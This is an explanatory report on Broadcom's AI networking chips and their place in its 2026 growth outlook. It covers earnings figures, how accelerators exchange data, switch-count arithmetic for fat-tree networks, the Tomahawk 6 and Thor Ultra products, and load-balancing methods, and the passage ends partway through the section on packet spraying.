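# Broadcom's AI networking chips and their part in its 2026 growth outlook

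## What Broadcom reported in March 2026, and how an AI cluster is connected

Broadcom Inc., based in Palo Alto, California, designs semiconductors and sells infrastructure software. Its artificial intelligence (AI) business has two parts. The first is custom accelerators, which are processors for AI calculations. Broadcom calls them XPUs and designs each one with a single customer, as it does with Google for the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). The second is AI networking, which covers the switches, network cards, optical parts and other components that connect accelerators into a cluster so that thousands of them can work on one model. The networking business does not depend entirely on custom accelerators, because Broadcom also sells networking chips for clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the accelerators that Nvidia and others sell to any buyer.

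### The results of 4 March 2026

Broadcom (2026) reported AI revenue of $8.4 billion for the first quarter of its fiscal 2026, which ended on 1 February. That was 106% more than a year earlier and a little over two fifths of total revenue, which was $19.3 billion. Hock Tan, the chief executive, attributed the growth to demand for custom accelerators and AI networking, and forecast AI revenue of $10.7 billion for the following quarter.

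The published accounts do not separate networking from accelerators, but Tan gave analysts the split the same day, as reported in CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* (2026). He said AI networking revenue had grown 60% in a year and made up one third of AI revenue. He expected that share to reach 40% in the next quarter.

One third of $8.4 billion is $2.8 billion for networking, which leaves $5.6 billion for custom accelerators. The growth rates imply that accelerators brought in about $2.3 billion a year earlier, so they grew by about 140%, more than twice as fast as networking. Networking's share must then have been a little over 40%, so the rise Tan forecast would return it to roughly that level.

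It was still a steep forecast. Forty percent of $10.7 billion is $4.3 billion, about half as much again as networking had earned in the quarter just ended, while accelerators would grow by only about 15%. Nearly two thirds of the new revenue would come from networking. (Tan rounded his shares, so these figures are good to a few percentage points at best.)

He also told analysts that Broadcom was "clearly gaining share in networking". The 40% figure can't establish that Broadcom is gaining share from competitors, because it is networking's share of Broadcom's own AI revenue, which also depends on accelerator sales.

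Tan's forecast for 2027 drew the most attention. He said he could see AI revenue of more than $100 billion, "from chips, just chips", and that Broadcom had secured the supply to deliver it. He included switch chips and DSPs, the signal-processing chips inside optical modules, as well as custom accelerators (XPUs). If networking kept the one-third share it had in March, it would bring in about $33 billion of the total, three times the annual rate of networking revenue in the first quarter. MarketBeat reported in June that the forecast was for Broadcom's fiscal 2027, which began in November 2026. By September Tan had raised the figure to about $115 billion, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

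Tan used the industry terms "scale out", "scale up", SerDes and direct-attached copper to explain why he expected so much from networking. His reasons are hard to follow unless you know what the chips in a cluster send one another.

### Why accelerators have to exchange data

A large model does not fit on one accelerator. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) considers Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and software can use perhaps four fifths of that, so holding the model takes 13 H100s. Training stores several more numbers for every parameter, which raises the minimum to 102. Finishing the training in 60 days takes far more, about 18,500 on the paper's assumptions, and Meta used more than 16,000. Newer open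 models are several times larger, with Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters.

When a model is spread over many accelerators, each holds only part of what the next step of the calculation requires, so they have to exchange data. How much they exchange, and how often, depends on how the engineers divide the work. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the options using a very small model (128 million parameters) on eight GPUs.

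In data parallelism, every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. Each computes its own corrections to the parameters, called gradients. The accelerators must combine their gradients before applying them, or the copies of the model would no longer match. In the example, this requires one exchange of 256 megabytes per update.

Tensor parallelism divides each layer of the model instead. Each accelerator computes part of the layer's result, and the group must combine the parts before any accelerator can start the next calculation. The exchange is smaller, about 50 megabytes, but it happens every 1.5 milliseconds while the data moves forward through the model. Pipeline parallelism puts less load on the network because each accelerator holds a run of consecutive layers and sends its output only to the next accelerator in line.

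Big training runs combine all of these, but some produce far more traffic than others. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, measured the traffic of three GPT-type models with 39 to 145 billion parameters and found that tensor parallelism produced more than 99% of it.

Serving a model, which means running it to answer users' requests, involves no gradients, but the model is still split across a group of chips. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, and with two exchanges per layer, the group must exchange data 252 times to produce a single token (a word or part of a word). If users are to get a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds, and the exchanges can take up a tenth of that time, Xu and colleagues estimate that each exchange must finish in 4 to 10 millionths of a second. Each message is only about 33 kilobytes, so the link's delay matters much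 more than its capacity.

Many recent models add another kind of traffic because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them (8 of 256 in DeepSeek-V3). The experts sit on different accelerators, so tokens have to travel to them and back. An accelerator that sends out 512 tokens at once may move a total of 117 megabytes in both directions. The load is uneven because some experts receive more tokens than others.

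### An all-reduce among four accelerators

Data and tensor parallelism both rely on an exchange called the all-reduce. Every accelerator starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists.

Accelerators usually add up large lists by passing data around a ring. If each one sent its whole list to all the others, every accelerator in a group of four would send three full lists, and traffic would rise rapidly as the group grew. In a ring of four, A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Each splits its list into four chunks, and the table below shows each chunk as a single number. A's numbers are units, B's tens, C's hundreds and D's thousands, so the digits show whose contributions have arrived. Bold marks a finished sum.

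| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 |
| After step 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4004 | 11, 20, 30, 40 | 100, 220, 300, 400 | 1000, 2000, 3300, 4000 |
| After step 2 | 1, 2, 3303, 4004 | 11, 20, 30, 4044 | 111, 220, 300, 400 | 1000, 2220, 3300, 4000 |
| After step 3 | 1, **2222**, 3303, 4004 | 11, 20, **3333**, 4044 | 111, 220, 300, **4444** | **1111**, 2220, 3300, 4000 |
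| After step 6 | **1111, 2222, 3333, 4444** | **1111, 2222, 3333, 4444** | **1111, 2222, 3333, 4444** | **1111, 2222, 3333, 4444** |

In step 1, A sends its first chunk to B, B sends its second to C, C sends its third to D, and D sends its fourth to A, all at the same time. Each receiver adds what arrives to its own version of that chunk. In steps 2 and 3, each accelerator passes on the partial sum it has just made, and the next one adds its own version of that chunk. *EQuARX* (2025) illustrates this half of the procedure, the reduce-scatter, with four TPUs.

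After three steps, each accelerator holds a different finished sum. In three more steps, called the all-gather, the accelerators pass the finished sums around the ring without doing any more addition.

Each accelerator has now sent six chunks, each a quarter of the list. That is one and a half times the list, compared with three times for the obvious method. In general, with *p* accelerators and a list of size *M*, each one sends 2 × (*p* − 1)/*p* × *M*, which is always less than twice the list. But the number of steps, 2(*p* − 1), grows with the group, and each step adds a fixed delay for starting up and synchronising. For short messages, as in serving, Avesani and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the ring with a tree, which moves the same total amount of data in fewer steps.

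### What a slow link costs

If the link from B to C runs at half speed, each of the six chunks B sends over it takes twice as long, and so does the whole all-reduce, even though the other three links work normally. D cannot pass on a sum until it receives it from C, and A must then wait for D. *Symphony*, a paper on this problem, states that the transfers must start and finish in lockstep for the all-reduce to run at full speed (*Symphony*, 2026).

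Meanwhile, the processors are idle. If 1,000 accelerators are idle a quarter of the time, their owner has in effect bought 250 that never work. Since most of the money goes to accelerators, spending more on a faster network can lower the whole cluster's cost per unit of work.

Li and colleagues had records from a partner company that was training five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs. Communication took up to 20% of the training time for the least affected model and up to 55% for the most affected. These are peaks, and neither the company nor the models are named, so it's hard to know how typical they are. The processors aren't idle for all of that time, since some transfers can run while they calculate. But the all-reduces of tensor parallelism usually can't, because the next calculation depends on their result.

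A faster link does not recover all the lost speed either. The same researchers found that small messages, large groups and synchronisation all keep the actual speed below what the links could carry.

### Switch chips, ports, lanes and network cards

Connecting each of 1,000 machines directly to every other would take nearly half a million cables, so networks use switches instead. Data travels in packets, each with a header that gives its destination. A switch chip receives packets on many ports, reads their headers and forwards each packet through the right port. A chip's radix is the number of ports it offers at a given speed.

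A port is where a cable attaches. It consists of one or more lanes, each a single fast serial channel, and its speed is the lane speed times the number of lanes. Inside a chip, data moves along many slow wires side by side. At the chip's edge, a circuit called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer) combines the data into one fast signal, and a SerDes at the other end of the link splits it again.

Broadcom's own network card shows the difference between lanes and ports. It has eight lanes of 100 gigabits per second, and *Thor Ultra NIC for AI and HPC Network Infrastructures* (Shah, 2026) lists the ways to group them: one port of 800 gigabits, two of 400, four of 200 or eight of 100. The grouping changes how many separate connections the card can make but not its total bandwidth.

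A network card (NIC, or network interface card) connects a server to the network. In AI clusters, it can move data directly from an accelerator's memory to the memory of an accelerator in another server, without going through either server's main processor. This is called remote direct memory access. Inside the server, data usually travels between the card and the accelerator over PCI Express, the standard connection for components in a computer.

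Network speeds are given in bits per second, but memory is measured in bytes, which are eight bits each. An 800-gigabit card therefore moves at most 100 gigabytes per second.

### Scale-up, scale-out and scale-across

Clusters have more than one kind of network because an 800-gigabit card, at 100 gigabytes per second, is too slow for some of the traffic between accelerators. Xu and colleagues calculated the traffic from tensor parallelism when eight accelerators run Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 tokens at once. Each accelerator sends about 470 megabytes in a single all-reduce, and needs 235 to 470 gigabytes per second to finish in one or two milliseconds. An 800-gigabit card would take 4.7 milliseconds even if one accelerator had it to itself, and accelerators often share cards.

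The largest and most time-sensitive exchanges run over a **scale-up network**, a set of very fast links that let a group of accelerators work almost as one machine and access each other's memory. Shah's slides place this network inside a single rack. Xu and colleagues argue for defining it by performance rather than by location or number of accelerators. They count a network as scale-up if it gives the whole group sharing a model enough speed with low, predictable delay, even when the group fills several racks. Their definition better reflects where the technology is going, but "inside the rack" is close enough for most purposes.

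The **scale-out network** joins racks into a cluster inside a data centre. Accelerators send each other messages through network cards and usually several layers of switches. This network suits data parallelism, which requires large exchanges only once per update. Serving depends on it less because a company normally runs many independent copies of a model, which don't need to exchange data with each other while generating an answer.

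A **scale-across network** joins clusters in separate buildings or sites.

*Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026) gives Broadcom's rough limits. Scale-up covers fewer than 2,000 accelerators, with a round trip under 5 microseconds. Scale-out goes up to about half a million, at under 15 microseconds. Scale-across reaches past a million, over distances of 1 to 100 kilometres, and the round trip takes milliseconds. At the far end of that range no chip can shorten the round trip much, because light needs about a millisecond to go 100 kilometres through glass fibre and back. These are a supplier's design ranges, not measurements of existing clusters.

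Broadcom (2026) set out its AI networking range in a release on 12 March, and most of the products clearly belong to just one type of network. Tomahawk 6 is an exception, which Broadcom offers for both scale-up and scale-out (*Networking for AI*). Optical parts belong mainly to scale-out, where the distances are too long for copper, though in the March release Broadcom also predicts a move to optical links for scale-up. PCI Express switches work on a smaller scale than any of the three networks, which Tan calls "scaling in" (transcript of his September call, StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*).

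| Broadcom product | Where it works |
|---|---|
| PCI Express switches | Inside the server ("scaling in") |
| Tomahawk Ultra switch chip | Scale-up |
| Tomahawk 6 switch chip | Scale-out, also scale-up |
| Thor Ultra network card | Scale-out |
| Optical DSPs, lasers and co-packaged optics | Mainly scale-out |
| Jericho 4 switch chip | Scale-across |

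## Why larger clusters need more networking chips

A switch chip can connect only as many accelerators as it has ports. In larger clusters, engineers connect switches to other switches, so many of the ports link switches to each other rather than to accelerators. The number of chips therefore depends on both the number of accelerators and the number of switch layers, or tiers, between them.

### Counting the chips

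The standard layout is the fat-tree, a form of Clos network. Suppose every chip has *k* ports. A chip in the bottom tier uses half of them for endpoints (the ports of the accelerators' network cards) and half for links up to the next tier. Because the halves are equal, the uplinks can carry all the traffic even if every endpoint sends at full speed. A network with fewer uplinks is oversubscribed.

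In a two-tier network, each bottom chip has one link to each top chip. It has *k*/2 links going up, so there are *k*/2 top chips. Each top chip has *k* ports, so there can be *k* bottom chips. That gives:

- *k* × *k*/2 = *k*²/2 endpoints
- *k* + *k*/2 = 3*k*/2 chips
- 3/*k* chips per endpoint

A three-tier network groups its bottom and middle chips into pods. Each pod has *k*/2 bottom chips and *k*/2 middle chips, and serves *k*²/4 endpoints. Up to *k* pods can share a top tier of *k*²/4 chips. With all *k* pods, the network has *k*³/4 endpoints and 5*k*²/4 chips, or 5/*k* chips per endpoint.

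Counting ports gives the same result more simply. Every endpoint uses one port on a bottom-tier chip. Each further tier adds one link per endpoint, which uses two more ports, so an endpoint uses one port in a single-tier network, three with two tiers, five with three and seven with four. Cano, Brinza and colleagues (2026) give the general formula in *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* and work out what a fourth tier requires. With 64-port switches, two tiers reach 2,048 endpoints and three reach 65,536. Going beyond that requires a fourth tier, with 40% more switches and 50% more cables between switches per endpoint, which they call prohibitive.

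The number of chips grows in proportion to the cluster, but jumps when the cluster needs another tier of switches. With 256-port chips, 384 chips in two tiers can connect 32,768 endpoints. Connecting twice as many endpoints takes three tiers and 1,280 chips, 3.3 times as many chips.

### A better chip means fewer chips

Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chip carries 102.4 terabits per second (Tb/s), enough for 512 ports at 200 gigabits per second. Its predecessor, Tomahawk 5, has half the capacity, enough for 256 ports at that speed. The table compares the two chips in a cluster of 131,072 endpoints, the most that 512-port chips can connect with two tiers of switches.

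| | 512-port chips | 256-port chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | 2 | 3 |
| Bottom chips | 512 | 1,024 |
| Middle chips | none | 1,024 |
| Top chips | 256 | 512 |
| All chips | 768 | 2,560 |
| Links between switches | 131,072 | 262,144 |

Broadcom used this example when it launched Tomahawk 6. Peter Del Vecchio, who manages the product line, explained it in The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*. A network built with the older chips needs 3.3 times as many switches and 1.7 times as many optical modules, the plug-in parts that convert signals to light. Del Vecchio said optics use about 70% of the network's power, and the two-tier network uses about half as much power overall.

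The power claim is plausible but a little generous. If optics use 70 of every 100 watts in the three-tier network, using three fifths as many modules cuts that to 42. The other 30 watts fall to 9 if each new chip draws as much power as an old one, or to 18 if it draws twice as much, for a total of 51 to 60 watts.

In this example, Broadcom sells 70% fewer switch chips to the cluster, and would have to charge 3.3 times as much for each to earn the same amount. It also sells components for optical modules, and the cluster now needs fewer of those. Individual switches need fewer chips too. A switch with 128 ports at 800 gigabits takes six of the older chips, four in the bottom layer and two in the top, but only one Tomahawk 6.

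Chip makers have coped with this for years because, according to The Next Platform, networks have kept growing fast enough for them to make up the difference by selling more chips.

The comparison also somewhat overstates the new chip's advantage, because engineers can build large two-tier networks with the old one. Tan told analysts in September 2025 that networks built with 51.2 Tb/s chips require three tiers, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025), but that depends on how engineers divide the ports. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include engineers from Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD, describes clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft that avoid the third tier. These clusters split each 800-gigabit network card into eight 100-gigabit ports and connect each port to a separate network, called a plane.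 At 100 gigabits, a 51.2 Tb/s chip has 512 ports, so each plane can serve 131,072 GPUs in two tiers.

Eight planes of 768 chips each make 6,144 chips. Without planes, the same chips would have only 64 ports of 800 gigabits each, and three tiers could connect at most 65,536 GPUs. A fourth tier would bring the total to 14,336 chips. The drawback of planes is that the network cards have to spread every transfer over hundreds of paths and handle packets that arrive out of order. MRC, the protocol in the paper's title, handles both.

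Splitting the 200-gigabit example into two 100-gigabit planes in the same way reduces the number of switches needed with the older chips from 2,560 to 1,536. Tomahawk 6 then halves that number, as expected from a chip with twice the capacity.

### Switch capacity inside the rack

The example so far covers only the scale-out network. Each accelerator has much more bandwidth in the scale-up network, which should therefore need more switching per accelerator, even though it is smaller.

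Each GPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, has nine times as much bandwidth for scale-up as for scale-out. As Nvidia first described it, each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own scale-up connection. That figure adds both directions together, so it is 14.4 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way. For scale-out, each GPU has 1.6 Tb/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. StorageReview's figures for the previous rack, 1.8 terabytes per second and an 800-gigabit card, give the same ratio, and *Switching Efficiency* (2026) also uses it to model Nvidia's older DGX H100 server.

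Nvidia's current data sheet lists a lower NVLink bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second and a networking bandwidth of 0.45 terabytes per second, counting both directions. That is 12 and 1.8 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way, a ratio of 6.7. The networking figure is slightly more than the 1.6 Tb/s card provides, so it may include another connection.

Switch capacity per accelerator differs from bandwidth per accelerator, though, because data in the scale-out network crosses several tiers of switches. The rack has only one tier, and its nine switch trays carry 28.8 terabytes per second each. The total of 259.2 equals the combined bandwidth of 72 accelerators at 3.6 terabytes per second each. In the scale-out network, each unit of bandwidth uses three ports' worth of switch capacity with two tiers and five with three.

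| Tb/s per GPU, each way | As first announced | Current data sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up bandwidth | 14.4 | 12 |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Scale-up switch capacity, one tier | 14.4 | 12 |
| Scale-out switch capacity, two tiers | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Scale-out switch capacity, three tiers | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Scale-up capacity divided by scale-out capacity | 1.8 to 3 | 1.3 to 2.2 |

This lets us test Tan's June 2025 claim that customers were using more switches for scale-up than Broadcom had expected, with a density "5 to 10x more than in scale out" (transcript in Broadcom's *AVGO Q2 2025 Earnings Call*, 2025). He said this was why networking had stayed at about 40% of AI revenue when he had expected its share to fall.

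Tan didn't define density. The Nvidia figures support him if he meant the bandwidth leaving each accelerator, since 6.7 and 9 are both in his range. They don't if he meant the amount of switching a customer has to buy, because scale-up needs between 1.3 and 3 times as much as scale-out.

Some combinations reach the bottom of his range. An accelerator with 7.2 Tb/s inside the rack and a 400-gigabit card outside it would need six times as much switch capacity for scale-up as for a two-tier scale-out network. The scale-up network would also need more chips if each had less capacity. With 51.2 Tb/s chips in the rack and 102.4 Tb/s chips outside, the ratios in the table double, though reaching ten would still take an unusual cluster.

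The Nvidia rack serves only as a comparison, because Nvidia supplies the NVLink switches itself. Broadcom benefits when customers build their scale-up networks with Ethernet, the common networking standard that its switch chips use. On the June 2025 call, an analyst remarked that Broadcom's main customer wasn't yet using a switched scale-up network like NVLink. For such a customer, even a ratio of two would be a large change, because it would add a second network that needs more switching than the existing one.

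### Four causes of demand

One formula covers all of these cases. If *N* accelerators each have bandwidth *B* into a network with *t* tiers, and each switch chip has capacity *C*, then

chips = *N* × (*B*/*C*) × (2*t* − 1)

Connecting 131,072 accelerators at 1.6 Tb/s each through two tiers of 102.4 Tb/s chips takes 6,144 chips. The rule Del Vecchio gave The Next Platform leads to the same total, which is eight times the 768 chips in the 200-gigabit example.

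People often say that bigger clusters need more networking, but the formula separates several causes that have different effects on Broadcom's sales.

The number of switch chips a cluster needs rises in proportion to its number of accelerators (*N*). This is the simplest cause of networking growth and probably the largest, but it can't explain why networking would grow faster than accelerators, because a customer that buys twice as many of both still spends the same share on networking.

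Faster accelerators also need more switching, but switch chips have improved at the same rate. Network card bandwidth (*B*) doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 Tb/s between Nvidia's last two racks, and switch chip capacity (*C*) doubled from 51.2 to 102.4 Tb/s between Tomahawk 5 and Tomahawk 6. *B*/*C* is 1/64 in both generations, so a three-tier network still needs one switch chip for every 12.8 GPUs. Broadcom earns more from the same number of GPUs in the faster generation only if it charges more per chip.

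Increasing the number of tiers (*t*) from two to three raises the number of chips per accelerator by two thirds, and going from three to four raises it by another 40%. The industry is moving toward fewer tiers, which hurts chip sales. Both Tomahawk 6 and the multi-plane designs are partly meant to remove tiers.

Larger scale-up groups need more switching per accelerator only when they outgrow a single tier of switches. Broadcom advertises groups of up to 512 accelerators with Tomahawk 6, compared with 72 in Nvidia's rack. If a single tier can serve the group, each accelerator uses the same amount of switching whether the group has 72 members or 512. In the larger group, each accelerator's links go to more switch chips, and each chip serves more accelerators. Past 512, the group needs a second tier, which triples the switching per accelerator.

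Group size affects the choice of links well before it affects the number of switch chips. Tan said on the June 2025 call that copper cables were sufficient for most scale-up networks at the time, but that customers might need optical links somewhere beyond 72 to 128 accelerators because of the longer distances. A group of 512 could therefore bring Broadcom more optical revenue per accelerator without any increase in switch chips.

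In March 2026, Tan forecast that networking would make up a rising share of Broadcom's AI revenue. Growth in the number of accelerators is not enough to raise that share, but switched scale-up networks, higher prices per networking chip and more optical links could. So could sales to GPU clusters, where Broadcom supplies the network but not the accelerators.

### Networking's share of cost and power

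Networking accounts for roughly 10% of what companies spend on AI data centres. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of spending into $430 billion for computing hardware, $214 billion for buildings and other physical infrastructure, and $72 billion for networking. Networking is 14% of the spending on equipment alone. The earlier *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) also gives 10% of a data centre's cost as a common networking budget.

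A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If a tenth of that went to networking, it would come to nearly $4 billion. Only part of that could reach a chip supplier, because the money would also cover cables, finished switches and other companies' margins.

These estimates probably leave out much of the scale-up network. In its cost breakdown, Epoch AI counts the price of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks as server cost and the rest of the cluster's equipment as networking. The NVLink switches come with the rack, so their cost is included under servers. A customer that bought scale-up switches separately would report a higher networking share for much the same hardware.

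*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, estimates the cost of two-tier and three-tier networks built with 64-port switches. A two-tier network for 2,048 endpoints takes 96 switches and costs about $4,390 per endpoint. A three-tier network for 65,536 endpoints takes 5,120 switches and costs about $7,500 per endpoint. These counts equal 3/*k* and 5/*k* switches per endpoint, where *k* is the number of ports per switch.

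A separate price list gives nearly the same costs. *Opus* (Ding and Kataria, 2026) uses $583 for a 400-gigabit switch port and $719 for an optical module. Each endpoint in a three-tier network needs five switch ports and six modules (one for each port and one for the network card), for a total of $7,229. In a two-tier network, each endpoint needs three ports and four modules, for a total of $4,625. Optical modules make up about 60% of the cost in both cases, so a supplier that sold only switch chips would miss most of the spending.

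The network's share of power is smaller than its share of cost. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) compares plans for Nvidia H100 and GB200 systems and budgets 6% to 8% of the power for the network between racks. This budget is based on the number of switches and the average power of each, and it excludes scale-up switches, which again count as part of the rack. GPUs typically account for more than 70% of a rack's power.

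The share of the network's power that goes to optics is uncertain. Broadcom puts it at 70%, but Ding and Kataria's figures put it at only 23% in a three-tier network. They use 39.4 watts for each 400-gigabit switch port and 10 watts for each optical module. The port figure is a whole switch's power divided by its number of ports, and if that power is the manufacturer's maximum rating, it may already include the modules. Their figures are also for an older chip, Tomahawk 4.

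### Networks with fewer switch chips

The formula assumes that every accelerator can send data to any other at full speed. Many clusters don't need this and can be built with fewer chips.

The easiest way to use fewer chips is oversubscription, which means giving each bottom switch less bandwidth up to the next tier than down to its endpoints. If it has half as much going up, each endpoint needs one bottom port plus half a link to the tier above, which takes half a port at each end. The total falls from three ports per endpoint to two, so the 131,072-endpoint network would take about 512 chips instead of 768. But when every accelerator sends to a distant part of the cluster at once, each gets only half its normal speed. Araujo and colleagues kept the full bandwidth so that operators could place a job anywhere in the cluster without worrying about which accelerators are close together.

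Rail designs use the scale-up network to reduce the number of scale-out switches. In a cluster of eight-GPU servers, the first GPU of every server connects to one network, the second GPU to another, and so on, for eight separate rails. Each rail has an eighth of the endpoints and may need one fewer tier of switches. To send data to GPU 5 in another server, GPU 1 can pass it to GPU 5 in its own server over the fast internal links, and that GPU sends it along its rail.

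DeepSeek used this layout to train DeepSeek-V3, though it calls the separate networks planes. With 64-port switches, eight two-tier networks can serve 16,384 GPUs using 768 switches, while a single three-tier network would need 1,280. When DeepSeek tested whether the separation slowed training, 2,048 GPUs processed 272.80 billion tokens a day with separate networks and 272.52 billion with a joined one, a difference well within measurement error. The test covers one model on a cluster an eighth of the maximum size, but it's a direct comparison on real hardware and gives little reason to pay for the third tier.

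The savings grow with the size of the cluster. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* considers a data centre with 800,000 GPUs, each with an 800-gigabit card. A full fat-tree would need four tiers, 87,500 switches and 2.4 million links between them, and would cost far more than the $5 billion networking budget. Combining rails with planes cuts the cost of the switching chips by half and that of the links by two thirds.

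Some clusters carry part of their traffic without switch chips. In a torus, each accelerator connects directly to its neighbours (six in a three-dimensional torus) and passes on data meant for others. Google's TPUs use this layout. In *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026), McClure, Wilson and colleagues calculated how long the main data exchanges in training would take on a torus and on a three-tier Clos network.

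In calculations using recent link speeds, all-reduce is faster on the Clos network than on the torus at most sizes. The all-to-all exchange that mixture-of-experts models depend on is also faster on the Clos network once more than about 50 accelerators take part. The torus is always faster for all-gather, but mainly because it gives each accelerator six links, compared with one in the Clos network. Most of that advantage disappears when total bandwidth per accelerator is equal. The calculations leave out congestion, power and hardware layout, and they cover only training. Still, if mixture-of-experts models keep spreading work over larger groups of accelerators, the result favours switches, and therefore Broadcom.

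insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025) reproduces the company's release, which lists rail-only and torus networks among the layouts that the chip supports. Broadcom can therefore sell to customers who choose these designs, but it would sell them fewer chips per accelerator.

Optical circuit switches could further reduce demand. They steer light from one fibre to another without converting it to an electrical signal or reading packet headers, so they contain no switch chip of the kind Broadcom sells. However, each port connects to only one other port at a time, and changing the connections takes milliseconds or longer. Ding and Kataria's system, Opus, changes them during training, in the pauses between different kinds of exchange. They estimate that replacing the electrical switches in a rail network this way cuts its cost by a factor of up to 4.3 and its power by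 a factor of up to 23.

In simulations, training on 2,048 GPUs ran about 11% slower than with ordinary switches. Because accelerators cost so much more than the network, that slowdown could easily cost more than the network savings. The hardware isn't ready either. On a test system of four servers, the optical link recovered within about 200 milliseconds of a change, but the network cards took about six seconds to start using it again.

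## Tomahawk 6 switches and Thor Ultra network cards, which connect racks

Tomahawk 6 is Broadcom's largest switch chip for scale-out networks, and Thor Ultra is the network card at the server's end of the cable. Customers can buy them separately, but keeping a busy network running at full speed depends on both the switch and the card.

### Inside Tomahawk 6

Broadcom's Tomahawk 5, launched in August 2022, is a single piece of silicon, or die. Tomahawk 6 has twice the capacity, at 102.4 Tb/s, and divides the work between several dies in one package. A core die reads the packets' headers, queues the packets and forwards them. Smaller dies around it, called chiplets, hold the SerDes circuits that send and receive data. The 200-gigabit version has four chiplets with 128 SerDes each, according to The Next Platform, and every part uses a 3-nanometre process. Tomahawk 5 used the older 5-nanometre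 process, which needs more power for the same work.

There are two kinds of chiplet, so Broadcom gets two products from one core die. One has 512 lanes at 200 gigabits per second and the other has 1,024 lanes at 100 gigabits. Broadcom's Del Vecchio told Gazettabyte that the chiplets are the only difference. Customers can group the lanes of the 200-gigabit version into ports in several ways:

| Port speed | Lanes per port | Ports per chip |
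|---|---|---|
| 1.6 Tb/s | 8 | 64 |
| 800 Gb/s | 4 | 128 |
| 400 Gb/s | 2 | 256 |
| 200 Gb/s | 1 | 512 |

A port needs twice as many 100-gigabit lanes as 200-gigabit lanes to reach the same speed. Broadcom sells a version of Tomahawk 6 with 100-gigabit lanes because many accelerators, optical modules and network cards still use them, including the Thor Ultra card that Shah describes.

Del Vecchio recommends using many slower ports per chip for AI, rather than the few fast ones that ordinary data centres tend to use. Having more ports allows larger two-tier networks.

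Broadcom doesn't publish an exact power figure. Del Vecchio told Gazettabyte that Tomahawk 6 uses "well below 1,000 watts" and Tomahawk 5 uses less than 512 watts. Both limits come to about one watt per 100 gigabits per second, so they don't show how much the new process has improved efficiency.

By using several dies in Tomahawk 6, Broadcom also gave up a selling point. Its *High Performance Ethernet* (2025) promotes Tomahawk 5 as the only 51.2 Tb/s switch on a single die, with fixed latency and the lowest power. Marvell, a competitor, now makes a similar argument for its Teralynx T100, which puts 512 lanes of 200 gigabits on one die, close to the largest a chip factory can print. Marvell says avoiding chiplets cuts power by 25%, according to Morgan's *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* (2026).

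A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Morgan estimated from a photograph of the T100 that it has 608 SerDes, 19% more than Marvell advertises. He thinks Marvell included the extras so that it can still sell chips on which some SerDes don't work.

### When large flows collide

Older data centre networks rarely ran above 60% to 70% of their capacity, Del Vecchio told Gazettabyte, but AI clusters need close to 100%. Spare capacity makes up for poorly chosen paths. Without it, those paths overload some links while others sit idle.

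Suppose a bottom-tier switch has eight uplinks of 200 gigabits per second, and eight accelerators below it each start sending 200 gigabits per second to other racks. The uplinks have exactly enough capacity. Traditionally, the switch picks an uplink for each packet by applying a hash, a formula that produces an apparently random number, to the addresses in the packet's header. All the packets in a flow (one transfer between two endpoints) have the same addresses, so they take the same path and arrive in order.

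This works well for thousands of small flows, because the load evens out, but eight large flows almost never spread evenly across eight uplinks. The chance that each flow gets its own uplink is 8!/8⁸, or about 1 in 416. On average, 2.7 of the eight uplinks carry no traffic.

If two of the flows land on uplink 3, it receives 400 gigabits per second but can send only 200. The excess fills the switch's packet buffer at 25 kilobytes per microsecond, so each new packet waits behind a longer queue. After a millisecond, the queue would hold 25 megabytes.

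Before the buffer is full, the switch can send a pause signal to the devices that feed it. This avoids losing packets, but those devices' own queues then fill up, and they have to pause the devices behind them. The congestion spreads to flows that don't use uplink 3. Vaidya calls this a congestion tree. Alternatively, the switch can drop packets, which the sender then has to resend.

Even if no packets are lost, the two flows each get about 100 gigabits per second and take twice as long. If they are part of an all-reduce, the other accelerators have to wait for them.

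### Adaptive routing and packet spraying

With adaptive routing, the switch measures how busy its uplinks are and sends traffic to the less busy ones. Broadcom's basic version, dynamic load balancing, has two modes. One moves a flow to a different uplink only during a pause in its packets, so that earlier packets have time to arrive first and the flow stays in order. This mode does little for a large transfer that has no pauses.

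In the other mode, spraying, the switch picks an uplink separately for each packet. In the example, each of the eight uplinks would carry an eighth of every flow. That is 25 gigabits per second from each of the eight flows, or exactly 200 in total per uplink.

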